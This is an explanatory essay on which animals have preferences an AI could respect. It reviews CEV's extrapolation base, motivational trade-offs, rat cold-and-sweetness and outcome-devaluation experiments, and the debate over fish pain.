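# When does an animal have preferences that an AI could respect?

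## Reflex, nociception, feeling and preference

When animals pursue some things and avoid others, people ordinarily say that the animals want things. Biologists and philosophers have long argued over which animals this is true of, because much well-aimed behaviour requires no wanting. Some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence now give the question practical importance, since they would have an AI act on what animals want, or on what they would want under better conditions. Such an AI must first settle which animals want anything. An AI that excludes too many will override animals that have wishes of their own, while one that includes too many may sacrifice some of those wishes for the sake of animals that only react to their surroundings, as a thermostat does.

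### The hand on the stove

A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling pain. Nerve cells in the skin respond to the heat, and a circuit moves the arm. The first step is nociception, the nervous system's detection of a damaging or potentially damaging stimulus, with or without any feeling. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* lists a rise in blood pressure and the withdrawal of a limb as possible consequences, neither of which has to involve a sensation of pain. The withdrawal is a reflex, a fixed response to a stimulus that does not depend on the animal's other needs or on what it has learned. Someone carrying a full pan of soup may hold on for a second or two despite the heat, which suggests that something besides a reflex is involved.

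The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. Its 1979 definition included the phrase "described in terms of such damage", which critics said tied pain to speech. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a task force removed the phrase and added a note that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or any other animal. Peter Singer and two other philosophers, whom the task force consulted, had complained that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how anyone can tell. With animals, the main difficulty is telling whether they are in pain.

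Valence is how good or bad an experience is for the one who has it. Pain has negative valence, and the taste of sugar has positive valence for most people. Sentience here means the capacity for valenced experiences such as pain and pleasure. Some writers use the word more broadly. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, adopt a definition that includes every felt experience, even just seeing or hearing something. The difference matters particularly for insects, because some scientists have suggested that insects see consciously but feel nothing as good or bad. Such an insect would be sentient only in the broad sense.

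### Three senses of "prefers"

A behavioural preference is a stable tendency to choose one option over another, whatever produces it. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a behavioural preference for food, which it drifts towards by switching between swimming and tumbling according to the chemicals it meets. Farnsworth and Elwood class it with the systems that only react, in which a sensor compares a signal with a set point and a large enough difference triggers the action. The bacterium does not forecast anything, and hardly anyone thinks that it feels anything.

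A represented preference is a preference for something the animal represents, so the animal can be mistaken about how to get it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. He asked for box A only because of a false belief, so a friend who knows where the diamond is would not help him by handing over box A. A chemist can lure a bacterium with a substance it cannot digest, but the bacterium cannot be mistaken in the way Fred is, because nothing in the cell represents the food it failed to get.

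Felt preferences depend on valenced experience, which is experience that feels good or bad. Someone who has just stubbed a toe sits down and skips an appointment because walking hurts. If walking weren't unpleasant, they wouldn't have that reason to sit down.

Something can have a preference in one of these senses but not another. A chess program represents the positions it steers towards and can miscalculate how to reach them, but it presumably feels nothing. A newborn baby in pain may feel a great deal without representing anything that would relieve it. Philosophers dispute whether a preference that nobody feels deserves any weight, so an AI that recorded only "this animal prefers X" would still need to know which sense applied.

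Fred and his boxes come from the original statement of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and better, and were more the people they hoped to be. The AI would work out these idealized wishes and act where they agree. The beings whose wishes it considers form the extrapolation base. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the base to all existing humans and gives reasons for not including all mammals. One is that people might be wrong about how much mammals matter, but if leaving them out is a mistake, idealized human wishes will correct it. Another is that the extrapolated wishes of animals might be so strange that people would regret having counted them. The summary also appeals to fairness among humans, since people who care about animals can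 use their own share of influence to protect them, and others might object to a rule that settled the matter in advance. These arguments leave open whether a given animal has any wishes to extrapolate.

### Why researchers look for trade-offs

No one can observe another creature's feelings directly, so researchers look for markers, which are observable traits that make sentience more likely but don't prove it. Several published lists include the motivational trade-off, in which an animal balances conflicting motives in real time, such as by tolerating heat to get more sugar.

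*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a 2025 review of research on crustaceans, distinguishes a reflex, which should stay the same whatever else the animal needs, from a decision, which takes those other needs into account. If a hungry fish puts up with a shock that drives a well-fed one away, information about the shock and information about hunger must have been combined before the fish acted. The physiologist Michel Cabanac went further and proposed that animals make such comparisons in a common currency of valence, meaning how good or bad something feels. On his account, the animal weighs the pain of damage against the pleasure of food and carries on while the balance feels good.

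That last step is open to doubt. Brown and Birch (2025) discuss the reasons in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, though they defend the marker. They find it very plausible that a stimulus must reach central processing before it can hurt. But plenty of central processing is unconscious, including the early stages of vision and the cerebellum's control of posture. Researchers can compare conscious and unconscious vision, for instance by flashing an image and masking it before the viewer becomes aware of it. Brown and Birch know of no comparable work on trade-offs, and it is unclear whether anyone has studied if people make them any worse without conscious experience.

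Pain may even interfere with decision-making. In experiments, it distracts people from tasks as simple as telling high tones from low ones, and people in pain take more risks and put more weight on immediate rewards. These findings seem to conflict with Cabanac's view that pain helps in weighing options. Brown and Birch partly answer this by suggesting that animals may have an older way of deciding, in which feelings drive behaviour directly, without a careful comparison that pain could disrupt.

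Brown and Birch's most useful contribution is a list of seven mechanisms that could each produce a trade-off. Four involve sentience. An animal might deliberate consciously, for example, or it might feel only the strongest of several competing urges and act on that. The other three do not involve sentience. For example, one unconscious drive can suppress another, or an animal can form habits from a reward signal it never feels. A habit trained by pleasure may look the same from outside as one trained by an unfelt signal. Brown and Birch conclude that a trade-off alone is not strong evidence of sentience, but that its details can make the evidence stronger or weaker.

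The neurobiologist Brembs raises a related difficulty in a commentary on Birch's criteria for sentience. A male fruit fly will keep courting despite danger, as though he had weighed the risk against the chance to mate. Brembs attributes this persistence to a rising dopamine signal that progressively suppresses the neurons that detect threats, and he denies that the fly weighs a decision at all. He expects neurobiologists to find more cases like this, and warns that behavioural criteria could then be discredited one by one, even though the behaviour itself has not changed. The warning is a serious one, but it proves less than it might seem to. Human decisions also have circuits behind them, so finding a circuit is not enough to show that the animal decided nothing. We would also need to consider what kind of circuit it is.

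### A balance that no animal strikes

Natural selection also produces trade-offs, some of which look very like decisions. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, such as caterpillars and aphids, which usually occur in patches. Most of these wasps are short of time and usually die before they have laid all their eggs (Wajnberg 2006, *Time allocation strategies in insect parasitoids*). A wasp that stays on a nearly exhausted patch therefore loses time it could have used to lay more eggs elsewhere.

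According to the marginal value theorem, a forager does best to stay on a patch until its rate of finding new hosts there drops to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time. If all patches are alike, the best time to leave, t*, satisfies g′(t*) = g(t*)/(t* + T), where g(t) is the number of hosts found after t minutes on a patch and T is the average travel time between patches.

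A wasp doesn't need to work any of this out. Brown and Birch report that in some species, the wasp's probability of leaving a patch in any given period depends on how many hosts it has encountered there. To use invented numbers, the chance of leaving each minute might be one in ten for a wasp that has met no hosts, and one in fifty for a wasp that has met five. A wasp with this rule stays longer on richer patches, roughly in line with the theorem, without comparing its patch with the next one. Natural selection produced the rule over many generations, as wasps with less suitable probabilities of leaving had fewer offspring. The rule doesn't require a patch to feel good or bad. In a motivational trade-off, by contrast, the animal's behaviour results partly from representing and balancing the options at the time.

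Some models of patch-leaving include a quantity that their makers call the "motivation" to stay, which *When Parasitoid Males Make Decisions* treats as a hidden variable that energizes, directs and selects an action. A number that rises and falls would be enough to fill this role, although the name suggests a feeling. There is also evidence that the choice to leave can depend on more than the number of hosts. *Parasitic wasps avoid ant-protected hemipteran hosts* describes a wasp, *Anagyrus vladimiri*, that stings fewer mealybugs and leaves their colony more often when it detects chemical traces of the ants that guard them. The wasp could be following a fixed rule with two inputs, or it could be weighing the chance to lay eggs against the risk from ants. Farnsworth and Elwood suggest distinguishing such possibilities by giving the animal a conflict so new to it that a ready-made rule would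 probably give the wrong answer.

### Five candidate conditions

Experiments bear on five things an animal might need, beyond reflexes and inherited rules, before an AI could sensibly ask what the animal wants.

1. **Central processing.** Signals about damage and signals about other needs come together in a brain, or in something that does a brain's work, before the animal responds. This excludes a purely local reflex. It does not exclude much else, as the example of posture shows.

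2. **Graded weighing of competing motives.** As the sugar gets sweeter by small steps, the animal bears a little more heat. An abrupt switch at some level would fit a simpler story in which one drive shuts the other off.

3. **Choice by learned or remembered value.** The animal chooses before it meets the heat or the sugar, going by what earlier visits taught it. Farnsworth and Elwood attach great importance to a capacity close to this one, choice among predicted outcomes. They argue that an animal running on rules of the form "in state S, do X" would gain nothing from pain, because the rule already contains the answer, while an animal that compares possible futures needs some scale on which to compare them. That is a good argument for a common scale. Whether the animal must feel the scale is a further question, given that learning from an unfelt reward signal is also possible.

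4. **Representation of the thing wanted.** This is Fred's condition. An animal that meets it pursues the food itself and can be wrong about where the food is. An animal that is merely drawn to a smell that usually accompanies food does not meet it, however reliably the smell leads to a meal.

5. **Felt valence.** Getting the thing, or missing it, is good or bad for the animal from its own point of view. No experiment measures this directly, and researchers have to infer it from conditions like the other four and from what they know of the nervous system.

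None of these is automatically the right threshold, and they need not appear in this order. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter will treat the first four as evidence for the fifth, while someone who gives weight to unfelt wishes might stop at the fourth. Evidence on felt valence is likely to stay incomplete for many species, so Birch has proposed the categories "sentience candidate" and "investigation priority" for deciding on precautions while doubt remains. There is least doubt about mammals, which most scientists now accept are sentient, and some of the earliest careful work on trade-offs used rats.

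## Rats: weighing cold against sweetness, and what survives without a forebrain

Brown and Birch recount a 1982 study by the physiologists Johnson and Cabanac in which rats had to go through a cold tunnel to reach food. The rats made fewer trips and ate more on each, which spared them much of the cold. But rats also adjust their meals when getting food is merely tedious. In *Ambient temperature and food costs*, caged rats had to press a bar to start each meal. The number of presses required affected how often they ate and how much they ate at a time, but not how much they ate overall, at both 24 °C and 0 °C. The change in meals therefore shows that rats respond to what they must do to get food, but not that doing it feels bad.

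Cabanac and Johnson then removed the need to go out for food. Cabanac (1991) reports that they trained rats for several weeks to eat only between ten in the morning and noon, when the rats had unlimited ordinary chow in a warm shelter. Once a week, the rats could also find much tastier food at the end of a zigzag maze, 16 metres away, in moving air at −15 °C, which would kill a rat that stayed in it. The rats ran to the bait, ate briefly, ran back to warm up and went out again. They ate as much as half of the day's food this way, although they rubbed their ears and bare skin and sometimes got frostbite. When the bait was less tasty, they went out only once or twice and came back sooner.

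Hunger alone cannot explain these trips, since the rats could eat chow without going into the cold. They tolerated more cold when the food on offer was better. They also had to set out before tasting the bait, so memory probably guided them, perhaps with help from smell. The groups in this line of work could be small. *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l’aliment sur le comportement alimentaire* (Swiergiel and Cabanac, 1988) used seven animals to study whether rats that must endure cold to get food still adjust their intake to its energy content.

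### A surface of cold and sweetness

Balasko and Cabanac measured this trade-off in more detail in 1998. They deprived rats of water and let them cross a tunnel to a drink sweetened with saccharin, varying the tunnel's temperature and the saccharin concentration. Saccharin supplies no useful energy, so a rat that drank more of a sweeter solution was not making up for missed calories. According to Brown and Birch, the rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness. Balasko and Cabanac fitted a surface to these results, which let them predict how much a rat would drink at a combination of temperature and sweetness it had not yet encountered.

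The surface is a function V = f(T, s), where V is the amount drunk, T the temperature and s the concentration of saccharin. The rat drinks the same amount all along a contour line, because the extra sweetness exactly offsets the extra cold. In an invented example, if a rat drinks 6 millilitres of a weak solution at 10 °C and 6 millilitres of a strong one at 0 °C, the added sweetness offsets ten degrees of cold. At any point on the surface, the exchange rate is (∂f/∂s)/(∂f/∂T), in degrees per unit of concentration.

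Much earlier studies of eating under electric shock found that one motive abruptly stopped affecting behavior once the other reached a certain level. The smooth surface suggests instead that the rats took both motives into account throughout. It supports this only if individual rats show the same smoothness, because averaging many rats that each give up abruptly at a different temperature would also produce a gentle slope. Rats also lick less at chilled sugar water than at sugar water at room temperature, so unless the experimenter keeps the liquid warm, a cold tunnel might make the reward worse as well as the journey.

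Shizgal and Conover provide better evidence of a single scale in *On the neural computation of utility*. Their rats worked for electrical stimulation of the brain, which animals never seem to get enough of. One rat worked for trains of 34 and 38 pulses when there was no sucrose, but passed them up when sucrose was available. It seems to have compared the two rewards and taken the larger, because if it had simply taken any stimulation above a threshold, the sucrose would have made no difference.

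Such comparisons may not require a mammal's brain. In *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict between temperature regulation and palatable food*, Balasko and Cabanac reported that young iguanas visited a lettuce bait less often, and fed on it for less time, as the air around it got colder. The lizards did not need the lettuce, and they stayed just as long after one day without it as after eight.

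### Pleasure as a common currency

An animal often cannot satisfy two needs at once, so its brain must rank them. Ethologists had already argued that this requires a common scale. Cabanac's common-currency hypothesis holds that the scale is pleasure and that the animal does whatever gives the largest sum. Suppose that going for the bait raises a rat's pleasure of taste from *a* to *A*, while entering the cold lowers its pleasure of temperature from *B* to *b*. The rat goes if *A* + *b* > *a* + *B*, which means it gains more from the food than it loses to the cold. With invented values, if chow rates 1 and the warm shelter 2, staying at home totals 3. A bait worth 8 in a cold worth −3 totals 5, so the rat goes. A blander bait worth 4 in the same cold totals only 1, so the rat stays.

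Pleasure could serve this purpose because it varies with the body's needs. Moderate heat on the skin feels pleasant to a chilled person but unpleasant to someone who is overheated. Cabanac calls this dependence alliesthesia. A rat with such feelings could choose well without knowing anything about its body temperature or blood sugar.

People can report their pleasure, so Cabanac tested the hypothesis on them. In one session, twelve volunteers played a video game for an hour and rated their enjoyment every five minutes. In another, they rated the temperature of a room as it cooled from 25 to 7 °C. In a third, they played the game in the cooling room and could leave when they liked. If people act on the sum of the two ratings, each should have left when it reached zero. The predicted times ranged from about five minutes to more than an hour, and their correlation with the actual times was about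 0.98. On average, people stayed about five minutes longer than predicted, which Cabanac explains by the fact that at zero there is no more reason to leave than to stay.

Another possible explanation for those extra minutes is that the game dulled the discomfort of the cold. *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* cites evidence from animals and people that a reward can dull pain, and describes a model in which opioid pathways running down from the brain produce this effect. If a good game similarly dulls the discomfort of cold, ratings from separate sessions will overstate how bad the room felt to someone who was playing. The quantities in Cabanac's sum would then affect one another, and adding up ratings taken one at a time would give only an approximation.

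Cabanac found similar agreement when volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill and chose between steeper slopes and colder air. They chose combinations whose separate ratings added up to a high total. Other volunteers were paid for each moment they put up with cold or with pain in their thighs, and they held out longer when the pay was better. These experiments are strong evidence that reported pleasure predicts what people choose, but they do not show that people use felt pleasure to compare the options. An unfelt process might settle the values first and then produce both the choice and the rating. Cabanac calls the summation "hardly conscious". Rats give no ratings, so inferring feelings from their choices depends on an analogy with people. The neural circuit is not well understood either. In 2023, *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* noted that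 there was no neurobiological explanation of how even hunger and thirst jointly organize behaviour when both are present.

### The objection from attention

The philosopher Simon Brown doubts that even humans have a common currency in their experience. His reason, given in a commentary on crustacean sentience, is that pain distracts. Brown and Birch cite the trouble people in pain have telling tones apart, and experiments in which pain made people worse at reporting whether a letter on a screen matched the one shown two letters earlier. The threat of greater pain made some such disruptions worse. Someone deciding whether to have an operation will probably think more clearly if a scan has revealed the problem than if it is hurting at the time.

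Valence may not cause all of this. Viewers can miss what appears in the few hundred milliseconds after an emotional picture, but very unexpected pictures have a similar effect, so the effect may depend on how striking a picture is. The objection also applies more to severe pain than to mild discomfort. Cabanac's volunteers were in real pain when they contracted their thighs for money, and they still held out longer when the pay was higher, although holding out takes little thought.

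In the older way of deciding that Brown and Birch suggest, the distraction itself might determine what the rat does. Sharp cold would pull the rat away from the sweet drink, more urgently as the cold got worse, and the rat would not have to compare sweetness with cold. This would be faster than deliberation. It could also produce a smooth surface like Balasko and Cabanac's, if the strength of each feeling fluctuates from moment to moment and the feeling of cold is the stronger one slightly more often with each degree the temperature drops. Smoothness is therefore weaker evidence for a common currency than Cabanac supposed, even if the rats do feel the cold.

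Some human evidence fits the idea of a fast, feeling-driven mode. Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007), in *Decision making*, asked people to rate how pleasant they found decisions about political and social problems, and then to choose among them. People mostly chose the decisions they had rated as pleasant, but slower respondents did so less than faster ones. However, answering a questionnaire is very different from facing a freezing tunnel, and finding a political decision pleasant may be little more than agreeing with it.

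An AI watching a rat in the cold would need to know which account is right. If the rat is weighing its options, its behaviour shows how much cold a given sweetness is worth to it. If pain has driven it from the drink, the same behaviour may show only which feeling was stronger at that moment, and the rat might choose differently from its warm shelter. Brown and Birch propose testing this by comparing the trade-off an animal makes while the unpleasant stimulus is present with the one it makes from memory. The results would need careful interpretation, since people sometimes choose more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

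### The lever and the spoiled food

A rat might trade cold against sweetness without having any particular food in mind. Outcome devaluation, a three-step procedure, tests whether it has one in mind.

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food, such as sugar pellets.
2. Take the lever away. Let the rat eat the same food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds the rat refuses the food.
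3. Give the lever back, but disconnect it so that no food arrives, and count how often the rat presses.

Leaving out the food in the last step is essential. If pellets still arrived, the rat could stop pressing simply because they now tasted disgusting. Without food, its illness can reduce its pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

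Adams and Dickinson ran a careful version in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made one of the two foods aversive by pairing it with illness. Rats pressed less if the illness had followed the food they used to earn than if it had followed the other food. Both groups had the same illness, so neither general malaise nor a dislike of the box can explain the difference.

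In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Heyes and Dickinson used this result in an account of when an animal acts on a desire. They require the action to depend on the current value of its outcome, which devaluation tests, and on whether the action produces that outcome. An animal can approach food without meeting either condition. In an experiment by Hershberger that they discuss, a food bowl retreated twice as fast as a chick ran towards it and came closer when the chick moved away. The chicks kept running at the bowl, whereas a chick that wanted the food and understood how to get it would have moved away.

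Lever-pressing rats meet both requirements, which suggests a represented preference. Their mistakes also suggest one. A rat that still likes the food keeps pressing the lever for a while after it is disconnected, much as Fred asks for the wrong box. Someone who wanted to help the rat would give it a pellet, because it presses only to get the food.

With enough training, a rat can end up pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned about 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned about 500. The usual explanation is that repeated reward gradually strengthens a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it. This link carries no information about the food, so a change in the food's value cannot weaken it. But Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation even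 after long training if they had been trained with a choice between two actions that earned different foods.

Young (1949) found that rats rank foods in very stable orders, though he could reverse a ranking by letting a rat fill up on its favourite before the test. *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes how he gave rats that preferred sucrose to casein, a protein, a diet that lacked protein. Such a deficiency can change the rats' preference, but their old habit of selection hides the change until the experimenter arranges an entirely new choice. Counting only their choices in the old apparatus would have led to the wrong conclusion about what they now preferred.

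In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson found that, after a single bout of illness, rats kept pressing for the food unless they had tasted it again before the test. Dickinson's group found a similar effect with thirst. Rats that had learned to press while very thirsty pressed just as much when they were less thirsty, unless they had already had the reward in that state and could have learned how little it was then worth to them. A rat can thus be wrong about the value of an outcome as well as about how to get it. In 1995 Balleine, Garner and Dickinson gave rats an anti-nausea drug before they tasted the illness-paired food again, and the food then lost less of its value. Dickinson and Balleine infer that feelings connect bodily needs with deliberate action, because the rat discovers what a food is worth by how it feels to eat it. The argument is attractive, and probably the closest that devaluation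 comes to evidence of felt preference. But the rat could learn the same thing from an unfelt signal of disgust, and experiments on rats with very little working brain show how much disgust-like behaviour such signals can produce.

### Rats without a forebrain

Researchers study a rat's response to tastes by delivering a solution through a thin tube into its mouth and recording how its mouth and face move, as Dwyer describes. A rat typically sticks out its tongue and licks when it receives sugar, whereas bitter quinine makes it gape. These responses look very like a human baby's expressions of enjoyment and disgust.

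In 1978 Grill and Norgren ran the same test on decerebrate rats, whose brains they had cut above the midbrain, disconnecting the forebrain. These rats did not feed themselves, so the experimenters had to feed them by tube. Yet they licked at sugar and gaped at quinine much as intact rats do. They also swallowed a sweet solution when they had gone without food and rejected it when they were full. Unlike intact rats, they did not learn to reject a taste that had come before lithium-induced illness.

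The decerebrate rat's swallowing varies with hunger, so it is more than a fixed reflex. The brainstem can combine a taste with a need, which satisfies the condition of central processing, at least for food already in the mouth. The rat seems to have lost the ability to seek out food, or to change its response to a taste because of what followed that taste before.

In an intact rat the forebrain also influences these reactions. Berridge (2003) attributes them to a network that includes the brainstem and parts of the forebrain such as the ventral pallidum, and reports that damage to the ventral pallidum impairs normal pleasure. He uses "liking", in quotation marks, for the core process this network carries out. That process may cause conscious pleasure through connections to other brain systems, but Berridge does not simply equate the two. A rat can also be prompted to eat without "liking"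 the food more. *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* reports that rats ate when their hypothalamus was cooled, but their facial reactions showed no sign that the food had become more pleasant.

James Grau and his colleagues studied learning in the spinal cord alone. In a 1998 study, they cut rats' spinal cords in the upper back, so signals from the hind legs couldn't reach the brain. They then shocked one hind leg whenever it hung down. Over the session, the rats held the leg up for longer and longer, and so received less shock. A second group got the same shocks at the same times, regardless of where they held their legs. These rats did not learn to hold the leg up, and they later had trouble learning to do so even when it would have stopped the shock. Someone who saw this behavior in intact rats might well say that the first group had learned to avoid pain and the second had given up.

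A behaviour is evidence of feeling only to the extent that it is more likely in an animal that feels than in one that does not. If decerebrate rats and isolated spinal cords feel nothing, several familiar signs of feeling are weak evidence by themselves. These include pulling a limb away, gaping at something bitter, swallowing more sugar when hungry, and learning to hold a leg in a position that avoids a shock. Learned taste aversion may be another. Decerebrate rats did not acquire it, but Cabanac notes that other researchers had induced it in anaesthetised animals. An intact rat may well feel something when it does any of these things, but the behaviour cannot establish that it does.

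The assumption that the reduced animals feel nothing is safer for the spinal cord than for the decerebrate rat. Hardly anyone believes that a severed cord has experiences, and the rat's brain received no signals about anything the leg learned. But the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex. Most researchers treat the decerebrate rat as a control that feels nothing, but if Merker is right, it might feel something, because it keeps its midbrain. The gape would then regain some value as evidence, though few neuroscientists would rely on it.

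The devaluation effect is harder to reproduce without a forebrain. Killcross and Coutureau showed in 2003 that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, keep pressing for devalued food even after moderate training. So this kind of choice depends on parts of the brain that a decerebrate rat cannot use. The effect is therefore a much better sign of a represented preference than facial or leg movements are, but it does not show that the rat feels the value it acts on.

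### The five conditions

Intact rats clearly have central processing, since signals of cold from the skin and sweetness from the tongue jointly affect how much they drink. The saccharin surface is good evidence of graded weighing, with the reservation about averages, and the choices between sucrose and brain stimulation support it. Rats also choose by remembered value when they set out through a frozen maze towards food they cannot yet taste. In at least some cases they represent what they want, because they work less for a devalued food even before they encounter it again at the lever. They do this for particular actions, not for everything they do. The same rat can press a lever to get a pellet in its first week of training and press it out of habit a month later.

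We still have to infer that rats feel pleasure and pain, though the inference is strong. Most of the support for it comes from the similarity between rat and human brains, not from these experiments. Humans have close counterparts to Berridge's network, and they report pleasure and pain. It would be odd if rats shared so much of this machinery, used it to make such similar choices, and felt nothing. Fish brains differ more from ours and lack a mammal's layered cortex, so this argument is weaker for fish, and the case depends more on their behaviour.

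## Fish: paying a cost for food, company or a painkiller

Biologists agree that trout, goldfish and other bony fish have nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damage. Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003) found them in trout in *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, and other researchers have found them in goldfish and carp. Biologists still dispute what the signals lead to. Escape proves little, because a reflex is enough to produce it. Yue, Moccia and Duncan (2004) tested 13 trout, which fled from a net at once but also learned to move away when a light warned them of it, and still did so seven days later. Other experiments give the fish a competing reason to act, such as hunger, a companion or fear of something new.

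### Food and company at the price of a shock

Millsopp and Laming (2008), in *Trade-offs between feeding and shock avoidance in goldfish*, taught goldfish to feed in one part of a tank and then gave them electric shocks there. With stronger shocks, the fish made fewer feeding attempts and spent less time there. With longer food deprivation, they made more and longer feeding attempts. The hungrier fish also made more escape movements as they entered the feeding area, so hunger does not seem to have stopped them noticing the shock.

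The response to the same shock changed with hunger, so it was not a simple reflex. Varying both shock and hunger is also more informative than only comparing hungry fish with fed ones. But a hungry goldfish may swim more, and so enter every part of the tank more often. The extra attempts to feed are therefore better evidence than the extra time in the zone.

Wild fish face a similar choice when a good feeding place is dangerous. In *A risk-balancing trade off between foraging rewards and predation hazard*, European minnows could feed at two patches, including one where they had met a model of a diving bird. They did not feed at that patch when both offered the same amount of food, but they went there when it offered more. The model was no longer there, so the minnows were responding to their earlier experience, as the rats did when they set out through the cold maze. Because the experiment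 involved fear but no injury, it is evidence about choice more than about pain.

Company, like food, can matter to a fish. Dunlop, Millsopp and Laming (2006) gave goldfish and trout electric shocks in particular parts of their tanks. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Goldfish remember pain*, the goldfish avoided those parts for at least 24 hours, while the trout returned more often. The fish also responded differently to the shocks when another fish of the same species was present. Dunlop concluded that the avoidance was not a reflex, since the fish learned it, remembered it and adjusted it to the circumstances.

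The companion result has simpler explanations than the usual one, which is that the fish weighs its safety against staying close to another fish. Many fish are safer from predators in a group, so they may have evolved to stay near others whenever something alarms them. Such a fish would stay beside its companion in the shock zone without weighing the shock against the company. A companion might also calm the fish, so that the shock drove it away less. Varying the strength of the shock and the number of companions would help to distinguish these explanations, because a fish that weighs one against the other should tolerate a stronger shock for a larger group.

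### Acid in the lip and a toy in the tank

Trout are normally wary of unfamiliar objects. In *Novel Object Test* (2003), Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle tested whether an injury would override this fear. They anaesthetised ten trout, then injected dilute acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) into the lips of five and salt water into the lips of the other five. After half an hour, they lowered a shape built from Duplo bricks into each tank, about 10 centimetres from the fish's head, and watched for 15 minutes. They did this five times, an hour apart, with a different shape each time. Another ten trout went through the same procedure with a familiar object, and a further ten received morphine before they saw the new objects.

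The table gives the average share of time that the fish spent within 5 centimetres of the object.

| Condition | Salt water | Acid |
|---|---|---|
| New object | 2% | 32% |
| Familiar object | 28% | 36% |
| New object, after morphine | 11% | 13% |

The trout injected with salt water kept well away from new objects but tolerated familiar ones, so the novelty bothered them. The trout injected with acid seemed much less bothered. They also rocked on the bottom and rubbed their lips against the tank, and morphine almost stopped the rocking. Morphine also made the acid-injected fish more wary, probably because it weakened the effect of the acid and the fish could then attend to the object. Morphine reduces fear too, and the salt-water fish approached new objects sooner after receiving it, but reduced fear alone would not have made the acid-injected fish more wary.

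The reported statistics overstate the strength of the result. There are 252 ways to divide ten fish into two groups of five, so even if every acid-injected fish had stayed closer to the object than every control, the probability of a split that extreme in either direction would be 2/252, or about 0.008. Sneddon and colleagues report a probability below 0.001, which they could reach only by counting each fish's five trials as if they came from five different fish. They also say that the acid-injected fish spent most of their time near the new object, but the average was about a third. Still, the difference was large and appeared at all five presentations. The median acid-injected fish spent between 21% and 36% of each trial close to the object, while the median control never reached 2%. The effect is probably real in these fish, but five fish is a small sample to generalise from.

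The trout's behaviour also differs from the goldfish's return to the shock zone, because the trout gained nothing by staying near the toy. Sneddon and colleagues suggest that the injury took up most of the trout's attention and left little for the object, which could be fatal if the object were a predator. This may be the same interference with decisions that Brown and Birch describe in people. If so, the trout's behaviour is some evidence that something like pain held their attention, but not evidence that they weighed it against their fear.

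### Relief from a lasting state

A reflex can move an animal away from a hot surface, but a fish can't swim away from acid injected into its lip. Sneddon and colleagues found that an injection of the strength they used affected trout for five or six hours. A fish that sought out a painkiller would be doing something no escape reflex could do, much as a person with a headache walks through the rain to a pharmacy.

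The best-known test of this used zebrafish, small tropical fish common in laboratories. In the usual account, the fish could choose between a furnished chamber and a bare, brightly lit one. They preferred the furnished chamber, even after an injection of acid. But when the water in the bare chamber contained a painkiller, the acid-injected fish spent more than half their time there, apparently giving up pleasant surroundings to get relief.

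This would be the most impressive of the four experiments if it were better documented. Accounts of it sometimes cite Sneddon's 2012 review, *Clinical Anesthesia and Analgesia in Fish*, but that review does not describe the experiment, so it gives neither the number of fish nor the results for controls. The controls matter because a drug might attract or sedate any fish, injured or not. There is still good reason to think the method could work. *Exploring the efficacy of immersion analgesics in zebrafish using an integrative approach* reports that zebrafish absorb the local anaesthetic lidocaine from the water, in amounts that rise with the dose, and that the drug reduces their reactions to a noxious treatment.

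Even if the result were well documented, the fish might have ended up in the bare chamber without seeking relief. Woodlice collect in damp places without looking for them, because they walk faster in dry air and slow down in damp air. Zebrafish would collect in the bare chamber in the same way if they swam restlessly while the acid stung and slowed down once the drug numbed their lips. Experimenters could test for this as they do with the rat's lever, by letting the injured fish learn what each chamber does and then offering the choice with no drug in the water. A fish that still went to the bare chamber would be acting on what it had learned about relief.

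The choice of drug also matters. Lidocaine blocks the nerve signal on its way to the brain, so a fish might seek it to stop a signal that it does not feel. In people, morphine acts partly by making pain less distressing. Sneddon describes an experiment in which morphine did not change the temperature at which goldfish tried to escape from heat, but did reduce the changes in their behaviour afterwards. This is what one would expect if the heat had caused a lasting unpleasant state. However, morphine has a drawback in choice experiments, because an animal may like it without being in pain.

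### The missing cortex

The neuroscientist Brian Key argues in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) that fish lack the brain structures that pain requires, so none of these experiments can show that they feel it.

1. What a piece of nervous tissue can do depends on how it is built.
2. In people, pain depends on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and on features such as its distinct layers and the dense connections within and between its regions.
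3. Fish have no cortex, and no other part of their brain has these features.

If all three are true, a fish's behaviour must have a cause that the fish doesn't feel, even if it looks like suffering. This is easier to believe given blindsight, a condition in which some people with damage to the visual cortex can steer around an obstacle or grasp an object while insisting that they see nothing. A fish might similarly do a great deal without feeling pain.

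Rose (2014), another sceptic, raises a problem with using brain scans of fish to answer Key. Scans have helped to find the areas involved in human pain because people can say that they are in pain while being scanned. Animals cannot, so a scan shows only that part of an animal's brain is active. Activity in a fish's forebrain after an injury would not settle whether the fish felt anything.

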